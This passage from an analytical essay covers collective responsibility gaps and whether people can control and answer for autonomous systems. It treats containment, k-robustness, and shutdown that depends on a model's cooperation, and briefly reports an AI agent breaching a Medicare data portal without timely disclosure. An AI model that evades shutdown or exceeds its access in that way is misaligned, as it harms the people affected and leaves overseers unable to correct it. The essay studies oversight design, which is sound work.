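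We can design the procedure so that somebody will be responsible, rather than look for someone to blame afterwards. Besides having the agents decide in order, we can give several decisions to the same agent.

Mohsen and Naumov illustrate this with the three lakes. The first factory can use Lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third C or A, and they decide in that order. If the first chooses A and the second chooses C, fish will die whatever the third does, and nobody is responsible. Putting the first two factories under one company doesn't help, because the third can still make fish die whatever the company chooses. But if one company controls the second and third factories, it can always respond to the first by using the two remaining lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die.

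They also argue that it can be good to have several responsible agents. A procedure has *peer k-oversight* if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. For example, suppose six factories discharge in turn, two on each side of a triangle of lakes, and four portions of pollutant kill the fish in a lake. If a single AI agent makes all six decisions, it can always spread the pollutant evenly, so there is no responsibility gap, but nothing protects the fish from its mistakes. If one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either can save the fish, whatever the other does, by sending one portion to each lake, because the other agent can then add at most two portions to any lake. Both agents are therefore responsible if fish die.

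Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions gives *k*-oversight, then some division among just *k* agents does, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding one. They treat having several agents who could each have prevented an outcome as a safety measure, whereas Jiang and Naumov treat it as a defect. Both views make sense, because two people who could each prevent a disaster make it less likely if both are careful, but more likely if each leaves it to the other.

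### Elected dictators

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures that end in Yes or No, where everyone knows what happened in earlier steps. They call a procedure an *elected dictatorship* if every path through it reaches a point where one agent can force either answer. They prove that the procedures without gaps are exactly the elected dictatorships, so a group can avoid gaps only by giving a single agent this power at some point on every path.

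One half of the proof is short. Someone who could have forced either answer could have forced the opposite of the actual one, so they are responsible for it. For the other half, suppose that somebody is responsible at the end of every path:

1. Take the earliest point on a path where anyone can force an answer. Say that Ada can force Yes there, but not No.
2. Nobody else can force No at this point either, because Ada can force Yes.
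3. Ada can keep playing for Yes. At each step, her action has at least one possible result that leaves her still unable to force No, since otherwise she could have forced it already.
4. If these results occur, the answer is Yes, and nobody could have forced No at any point. So nobody is responsible, which contradicts the assumption.

Ada must therefore have been able to force No as well, which makes her an elected dictator.

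The theorem covers some familiar arrangements. Suppose a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, who vote by secret ballot. No committee member can force either answer, but the dean could have chosen either one, and so remains responsible for whatever the committee decides. By contrast, to launch an American Minuteman II missile, the President must give an order and two officers must turn their keys at the same time. If they launch it, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. But if the country comes under nuclear attack and the President gives no order, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, since the President couldn't guarantee that the officers would turn their keys.

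The theorem fails when there are three possible answers. An agent may then be able to rule out any one answer, and so be responsible for whichever one results, without being able to force any of them.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that if agents choose one at a time and see all earlier choices, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If there are only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start. However, a procedure with a dictator can still have diffusion. For example, if the US Congress is treated as a single agent that can pass a bill and override the President's veto, it can force either result from the start. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, so responsibility is diffused.

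These theorems are compatible with Jiang and Naumov's claim that many non-trivial procedures have no gaps, because Naumov and Tao require a responsible agent for every result, while Jiang and Naumov require one only for bad results. When the factories have 10 kg each and decide in turn, both are responsible whenever the fish die, so there is no gap in Jiang and Naumov's sense. But if A holds back, the fish live and nobody could have forced their death. Naumov and Tao count this as a gap, and there is no dictator on that path.

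If we want to avoid both gaps and diffusion for bad results, however, we again need elected dictators, at least when each agent chooses once, in order. Assume that both good and bad results are possible at the start, and consider the first person on a path who can guarantee a good result. There must be one, or the path would end badly with nobody responsible. She will be responsible for any bad result that follows, so nobody after her may be. Her choice must therefore settle whether the result is good or bad, because if both were still possible, someone later could face the final choice between them and choose badly. She must also have a bad option, since otherwise the person before her could have guaranteed a good result by making the choice that leads to her turn. In the salsa team, Ann is in this position when she chooses last.

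### How hard is it to find a gap?

Shi shows that a computer can check a procedure for gaps in polynomial time if the procedure is drawn as a tree with all its possible endings. But the tree grows exponentially with the number of agents. Jiang and Naumov therefore describe a procedure with a logical formula that specifies which combinations of choices are acceptable, and ask how hard it is to check the formula directly.

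The difficulty of checking a procedure for gaps or diffusion depends on how often "every" and "some" alternate in the question. A procedure has no gap if for *every* combination of choices that ends badly, *some* agent had an action that would have worked for *every* later choice by the others. This is a Π₃ question. The 3 counts the blocks of "every" and "some", starting with "every". Checking for diffusion is a Π₂ question, which has one block fewer. Jiang and Naumov prove that both problems are complete for their classes. Computer scientists generally believe that each extra block makes the hardest questions harder.

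Checking for both at once is, surprisingly, easier than checking for gaps alone, as it is only Π₂-complete. The reason is related to the elected dictators. Once a responsible agent has chosen, later agents cannot change whether the result is good, so we no longer need to consider all their choices.

Deciding whether higher-order responsibility up to order *d* is enough to leave no responsibility gap is Π₂d₊₁-complete. The problem therefore gets harder as *d* grows, with each further order adding two quantifier blocks.

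### Did they know what to do?

The definition so far ignores what agents know. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, a self-driving truck with failed brakes is about to cross a junction. A woman driving towards it can avoid a collision by either accelerating or slowing down, but she doesn't know which of the two would work because she can't tell how fast the truck is going. She slows down, and they collide. She is responsible by that definition, because she had a strategy that would have prevented the collision. Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would agree. If her car were self-driving and received the truck's exact speed by radio, it would know that it had to accelerate, and it would be blameable if it slowed down.

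They therefore require that the agent or coalition *knew how* to prevent the outcome, with a coalition's members pooling what they know. The agents need not know that the outcome occurred, just as murderers are to blame for a death even if they never learn that the victim died.

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a similar account, on which a coalition is responsible only if at some point it had the power to avoid the event and was aware of this. A version about causes rather than awareness corresponds exactly to the "but for" test of whether the event would have happened without what someone did.

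Requiring knowledge creates more responsibility gaps. In 2017, an election for Northumberland County Council ended in a tie, and the candidates drew straws. The loser could have drawn the other straw but didn't know which one would win, so nobody would hold them responsible for losing. The knowledge requirement also complicates the theorem about elected dictators. If every path includes an agent who knows how to force either answer, there is no gap. But a procedure can also avoid gaps with agents who know how to force one answer and have a strategy for forcing the other without knowing which strategy it is.

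Under this definition, people who stay ignorant can still be blamed in some cases, if finding out was one of their available actions. If the driver could have switched on a radio and learned the truck's speed in time, she knew how to avoid the collision, by first switching on the radio and then doing whatever the information required. But if she did not know that the radio would help, she is excused, even if she should have known. US criminal law distinguishes between what people knew and what they should have known, and this definition covers only what they knew.

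### Does requiring a guarantee let too many people off?

Hardly anyone in a large group can guarantee an outcome. No voter, for example, can guarantee an election result. In their work on committees, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2018) therefore use a weaker test than a guarantee, which is whether a person failed to take the action that would have been *most effective* in preventing the outcome.

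Braham and van Hees study the "discursive dilemma". Suppose three people judge a job candidate on three criteria, and each thinks the candidate fails a different one. Each would reject the candidate, but a two-to-one majority thinks the candidate meets each criterion, so the committee appoints the candidate. Braham and van Hees show that even with their weaker test, a committee of this kind can avoid responsibility gaps (which they call voids) only if it is a dictatorship or if responsibility is *fragmented*, so that different people are responsible for different aspects of the decision. The weaker test therefore doesn't remove the tension between having someone to blame and sharing power.

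If agents are responsible only when they could have guaranteed a different outcome, chance can leave nobody responsible. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) describe two self-driving vehicles approaching a junction in snow. They crash unless at least one of them stops. Braking fails to stop the first vehicle with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. If neither brakes and they crash, neither is responsible by this standard, because neither could have guaranteed safety by braking.

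Mu and Najib measure how much each vehicle's choice raised the probability of a crash. If both had braked, it would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and since neither did, it was 1. The difference of 0.88 is what they divide between the vehicles, using the Shapley value, the general form of the index that measures voting power. It averages the effect of each vehicle's choice over both orders in which we could add the choices:

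- If only the first vehicle fails to brake, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.6. If the second has already failed to brake, it rises from 0.2 to 1. The average increase is 0.64.
- For the second vehicle, the increases are from 0.12 to 0.2 and from 0.6 to 1, and the average is 0.24.

The first vehicle bears the larger share of responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work. No agent is responsible for the remaining 0.12, since even the best choices would have left that risk.

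The same formula also gives sensible answers in cases without chance:

| Case | Responsible by the guarantee test | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| stocks of 20 and 10, both dump | A | A: 1, B: 0 |
| stocks of 10 and 10, both dump | A and B | ½ each |
| stocks of 20 and 20, both dump | nobody | ½ each |
| stocks of 20 and 20, only A dumps | nobody | A: 1, B: 0 |
| three passengers, none helps | nobody | ⅓ each |

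Dividing responsibility into shares leaves no gaps, and a factory that did not release its pollutant gets no share of the blame. But the shares always add up to the same total. If there were 30 passengers in the train car and any two of them could have stopped the bully, each would have a share of only 1/30. It's hard to believe that doing nothing is less wrong when more passengers are present.

The guarantee test can also be too harsh. Jiang and Naumov describe how the uncle of one of them braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind and seriously injured him. In their model, the lorry was too heavy to stop, so only the uncle could have prevented the collision, by driving on. He is therefore the only one responsible. One could reply that the model starts too late, because the lorry driver could have kept a greater distance.

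Preventing harm may also require a greater sacrifice than we can reasonably ask. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) discusses the death of a two-year-old girl in the Chinese city of Foshan in 2011. A van ran her over, and 18 people passed by before someone helped. Some people defended the passers-by by saying that helpers risked having to pay the medical bills. Cao and Naumov record how large a sacrifice a coalition would have needed to make to prevent an outcome, on the view that the greater the sacrifice, the less the blame. They count the full sacrifice involved in helping, rather than how much it exceeds the sacrifice the person actually made. Otherwise, a passer-by who was about to spend the same amount on a wheelchair for his sick child would count as sacrificing nothing by helping.

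*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) bases blame on how much more likely the agent believed the outcome was given what she did than if she had done something else. It also takes into account how burdensome the alternative would have been. Suppose a subway passenger thinks there is an even chance that somebody would join her in stopping the beating if she stood up, and that otherwise it will certainly continue. By her own estimate, staying seated makes the beating twice as likely to continue as standing up would. We can blame her for that without claiming that she could have stopped the bully alone.

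## Can people control and answer for what autonomous systems do together?

Suppose that Ada is a person, Ben and Cleo are machines, and the two-of-three lock guards something dangerous. Does Ada control whether it opens? We normally say people control whether something happens if they can both make it happen and prevent it. A group of people H therefore has what Wang calls full control over whether φ happens if ⟨H⟩φ and ⟨H⟩¬φ are both true.

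Ada has no such control, since she can't force either outcome on her own. If Ben were also a person, he and Ada would have that control together.

People who say that a system is under human control may mean something weaker. With M for the machines, the main possibilities are:

| Claim | Formula | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The people control whether φ happens | ⟨H⟩φ ∧ ⟨H⟩¬φ | whether they will use their power well |
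| The people can prevent φ | ⟨H⟩¬φ | whether they can bring φ about |
| The people and machines together can prevent φ | ⟨H ∪ M⟩¬φ | whether the machines will do their part |
| The machines can't ensure φ | ¬⟨M⟩φ | whether φ happens anyway |

For safety, the power to prevent something is often enough. In one of Wang's examples, several monitors can each trigger an emergency shutdown. Each can guarantee that the system stops, but none can guarantee that it keeps running, because another monitor might stop it. A designer may want no monitor to have full control, but this arrangement also lets one monitor's mistake stop the whole system.

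*Containment* means that the machines can't ensure φ, but φ can still happen. If Ada and Ben are people and Cleo is a machine, Cleo can't open the lock alone, but it still opens if Cleo turns its key and Ada carelessly turns hers. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang therefore warns that a system's inability to guarantee harm doesn't fully guarantee safety. It would be better to know that the people can prevent the harm. If they can, the machines are contained, because two groups with no common member can't ensure opposite results. But machines can be contained even when the people can't prevent the harm. If Dora is a person and Emil is a machine, Emil can't ensure that the matching-dial lock opens, and Dora can't ensure that it stays shut.

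*Beyond Ability* suggests a stricter standard, under which a system counts as contained only if it can ensure neither a breach nor the absence of one. Wang argues that a system able to prevent a breach could use that ability as leverage. But this standard would also rule out a useful guard, such as a machine that can keep a vault shut by itself.

### Testing the machines one at a time

Suppose again that Ada is the only person. An engineer tests Ben and Cleo separately and finds that neither machine can open the lock alone. Both pass, but together they can open it whatever Ada does. Alice and Bob likewise controlled the button together, though neither controlled it alone.

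The engineer can find out whether any group of the machines can ensure a result by testing all of them together as a single agent. If ten machines can't ensure it together, no smaller group of them can, so the engineer doesn't have to test each of the 1,023 nonempty coalitions.

This test may be too demanding if the machines belong to rival companies and are unlikely to work together. For such cases, Wang defines a system as *k-robust* with respect to φ if no coalition of *k* or fewer agents can ensure φ or its opposite. The two-of-three lock is 1-robust but not 2-robust. A lock that needs four of seven keys is 3-robust, because three keyholders can't open it by themselves or stop the other four from opening it.

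A guarantee assumes that the members of a coalition can coordinate, so the test may err on the side of caution by counting machines as dangerous when they would in fact fail to agree on a plan. But the test can miss dangers that depend on people's predictable behavior. If Ada turns her key every morning out of habit, Ben can open the lock on any morning it chooses, even though ⟨Ben⟩open is false. It was a mistake to assume Ben's help when we were asking what Ada could do, but when we ask what a machine might do, we should assume that it will get whatever help people predictably give.

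### When shutdown needs the machine's help

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes loss of control as occurring when a model "can no longer be reliably directed, modified, or shut down". Whether people can shut a machine down depends on how the shutdown works. If they can cut the power whatever the machine does, ⟨H⟩off is true. If they can only ask the machine to stop itself, it can carry on instead, so ⟨H⟩off is false, although ⟨H ∪ M⟩off is true.

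In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing concern in the industry. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

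These rules govern which of its available actions a model takes. As long as the model follows them, a request to stop works as well as a power switch. But people then depend on the model to follow the rules, much as Ada depended on Ben to get up in the morning.

One could reply that training might make a model unable to refuse a shutdown, just as Lehrer's man can't bring himself to take a red sweet. Refusing would then not be among the model's available actions, and ⟨H⟩off would be true after all. I think this reply is right in principle, but it makes the claim of control much harder to establish, because the model would have to be unable to refuse in every situation it might meet, including untested ones.

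People's control also depends on what they are trying to stop. If any two of three running machines can cause some harm, the power to shut down one of them isn't enough to prevent it.

### Finding out in time

The power to stop a system is useless if the people who have it learn too late that they need it. Suppose a machine provides a service and may develop a fault at any time. It causes harm three steps after a fault unless somebody has switched it off. People can switch it off at any time, but while it is running they can't tell whether it has a fault until they get a report.

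If the report arrives two steps after the fault, the people can keep the service running until they hear of a fault, then switch the machine off, and still guarantee that no harm occurs. If the report takes five steps, that plan fails. They can still guarantee safety, but only by switching the machine off before anything has gone wrong, which means giving up the service.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was not told until September. Even if ministers could have acted sooner, they didn't know about the breach.

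On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The agreement proposed in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and checks would help address late reporting.

It is harder to say what "humans must keep control" requires, because "humans" may refer to very different coalitions. If it means everybody in the world, the claim is weak, like other claims about what "all of us" can do. If it means the night shift at one data centre, the claim is much stronger, but the rest of us may not want those few people to have that power. If several governments would each have to restrain their own companies, they may, like Saudi Arabia and Russia, have no way to hold each other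 to an agreement. A demand for human control therefore needs to specify which people should be able to ensure what, and how quickly.

### Control without alternatives

So far, control has meant being able to ensure either of two results. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) defend a different notion in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's argument that responsibility requires a kind of control that doesn't depend on having alternatives. Frankfurt's Jones has this kind of control because he acts for his own reasons, even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

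Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for applying this idea to machines. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. *Tracing* requires that the system's behavior be traceable to at least one designer or operator who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for what it does.

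Neither notion of control implies the other. An operator who can approve or cancel each proposal a machine makes can ensure either result. But if she approves every one within two seconds without knowing what it is about, what happens doesn't depend on anything she cares about, so tracking fails. Conversely, a car's emergency brake may act too quickly for anyone to intervene. It can still be under meaningful human control if it brakes for the things its designers and the driver would want it to brake for, and somebody involved understands it well enough.

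Tracking seems to me the better account of what we want from a machine that has to act faster than we can, but it is harder to apply to several machines. Suppose two delivery robots each take the shortest route, as their owners wish, and together they block a street that an ambulance needs. Each robot tracks its owner's reasons, but what they do together tracks nobody's reasons, because neither owner wanted to block an ambulance or had reason to think about the other robot.

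### Who answers for a learning machine?

The tracing condition is meant to ensure that somebody is responsible. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. We hold the manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine responsible because they can know how it will behave. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so its makers and operators can't predict its behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it.

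In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers can say that everyone knew the weapon would make its own choices, and the commanding officer can say that her orders didn't determine the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

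Under counterfactual responsibility, by contrast, the officer is responsible for the deaths because she could have prevented them by not sending the weapon. She also knew how to do that, so she is responsible even if we add the requirement of knowledge. But by the same reasoning, anyone who lends a friend a car is responsible for the accident that follows. The users of a single machine could nearly always have left it switched off, so the question is usually which risks they can fairly be asked to answer for.

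With several machines, people can also lack the ability to prevent an outcome. Suppose three companies each release a trading program at the same time, and any two of the programs are enough to cause a crash. No company could have prevented the crash by withholding its own program, so there is a responsibility gap, as with the two factories that had 20 kg each. The gap would exist even if everyone could predict exactly what the programs would do.

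Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is exaggerated. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, points out that holding someone responsible covers several practices. Even if nobody deserves to be punished, we can ask the people behind a machine to explain what happened and put it right. Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when the gaps occur and why they would be bad. He argues that the two main concerns, about harmful consequences and the ethics of war, are weaker than they look. After all, the law can make a company pay for damage without proof that anyone was at fault.

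These replies are most convincing when it is clear whose machine did the damage. Each of the three trading companies can explain what its program did, but each can also truthfully say that its program would have been harmless by itself.

Christian List (2021) compares machines with organised groups in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. A company, like a machine, can do harm for which no individual is fully to blame, and we respond by holding the company itself responsible. List tentatively suggests that an AI system could be responsible in the same way if it could make moral judgements and act on them. Until then, he thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if somebody else accepts liability.

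The comparison has limits. A fine hurts a company because its owners want to keep its money, but it is unclear what would count as a sanction for a machine. Transferring liability settles who pays, but not who deserves blame. The comparison is also with group agents, whereas three trading programs that have never exchanged a message are more like the strangers in the subway car.

### Is there a limit to how autonomous machines can be?

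Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into a theorem. They consider people and AI agents who influence one another, and ask whether we can always divide the responsibility for an outcome among them in a way that meets four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only agents who made a causal difference to the outcome get a share. |
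| Foreseeability Bound | Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome when they acted. |
| Non-Vacuity | At least one agent's share is above some minimum. |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1. |

The theorem applies when influence forms a loop that includes both people and machines. In one of the paper's examples, a diagnostic program sends its output to a program that recommends treatments, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's response goes back to the diagnostic program.

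Each machine gets a score between 0 and 1. This is the product of two numbers, one for how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score of any machine in such a circle, and let *n* be the number of agents in the smallest circle, which Tibebu and Shemtaga write as |C_min|. The argument then takes four steps:

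1. Some outcomes depend only on the agents in this circle. By Attributability, nobody else can have a share of the responsibility for them.
2. The more autonomous the machines are, the less anyone in the circle can foresee. Nobody can give such an outcome a probability above 1 − Λ.
3. By the Foreseeability Bound, the agents in the circle can therefore bear at most *n*(1 − Λ) between them.
4. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. This is impossible if *n*(1 − Λ) is less than 1, which is the case whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

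The threshold 1 − 1/|C_min| is the "accountability horizon". It is 0.5 for a circle of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Tibebu and Shemtaga illustrate it with made-up scores for circles of three:

| Example | Λ | Most that the three can bear | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| clinic | 0.175 | 2.475 | nothing |
| trading system | 0.621 | 1.137 | nothing |
| the same trading system, more autonomous | 0.700 | 0.900 | 10% |

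The theorem doesn't apply if officials review what the machines produce and nothing goes back to the machines in the same round, because then there is no circle. Where it does apply, an audit or an oversight board can remove the contradiction only by making the machines less autonomous. Tools that let people see what a machine believes can do this, because they lower its autonomy score.

How much this proves depends on the axioms. Non-Vacuity plays no part in the contradiction, which comes mainly from the Foreseeability Bound and Completeness. Those two conflict even without machines. Suppose a builder, acting alone, drops a brick from a roof with a one in ten chance of hitting a parked car, and it hits the car. By the Foreseeability Bound, her share of the responsibility is at most 1/10, so at least nine-tenths belongs to nobody. Most of us would say that she is fully responsible, though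 the low odds may make her less blameworthy.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also argue that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. As the builder's case shows, this requires the probabilities the agents could have given to the outcome to add up to at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that they do, but the sum may be lower for an unlikely accident.

A machine's autonomy also doesn't necessarily prevent people from foreseeing harm, because its effects can be predictable even when its actions are not. If a machine picks at random among ten actions and nine of them do harm, nobody can predict which action it will pick, but everybody can foresee harm with a probability of 0.9.

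Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the result on 3,000 randomly generated cases with five people and five machines each, 1,000 at each of three densities of connection. Some responsibility was left over in every case above the threshold that contained a circle, and none in any case below the threshold. But they calculated the remainder from the same formula that gives the threshold, so the test shows that their program agrees with their algebra. They present it as a check of internal consistency and leave measuring real systems to later work.

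The theorem's contradiction depends on dividing responsibility among individuals. It disappears if we ask only whether the group as a whole made a causal difference, as Tibebu and Shemtaga note in connection with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. They leave an account of responsibility shared by coalitions to a companion paper. The objection raised in the case of the 30 passengers also applies to completeness, which fixes the total in advance too.

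### Machines that can give an account

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what a machine would need to help hold others to account and be held to account itself, setting aside the question of who is to blame. On the view they adopt, the process begins when one agent explains its conduct to another. The two then debate the explanation, and the agent who asked for it reaches a judgement. The judgement may lead to a sanction, compensation, a correction or a change in the rules.

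They illustrate this with robots that help after an earthquake under a human operator. A robot carrying supplies makes way for another that is rescuing casualties, runs into an obstacle that isn't on its map, and arrives hours late. Meanwhile, the wounded get worse. The operator asks the robot why it didn't request a new aerial survey. It answers that its rules allow this only if its map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour, sends a large drone with the supplies, and tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance.

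A few days later, several of the drones stop working. The operator's supervisor asks for an explanation and learns that the operator postponed the maintenance without consulting a technician. From then on, operators have to consult a technician before postponing maintenance.

It would be hard to say who was responsible for the late delivery, since the robots followed their rules and nobody knew about the obstacle. But the questions were still useful, because the operator learned from the answers which rule to change. The operator also learned of a mistake by a person, which would have been missed if the inquiry had covered only the machines.

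A machine can only answer such questions if it has kept a record of what information it had at each decision, which options it evaluated and what happened next. Cranefield and Oren regard how much to record as an open problem, because nobody can be sure in advance what will be relevant, and the records may contain private information about other people. They also warn that each inquiry tends to add a rule, so it is better to aim a remedy at the agents that need it.

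The earthquake case works smoothly partly because the operator can change the robots' rules and the robots follow the new ones. If the robots belonged to five countries and each took orders only from its own country, the operator could ask the same questions and get the same answers, but might not be able to change anything.
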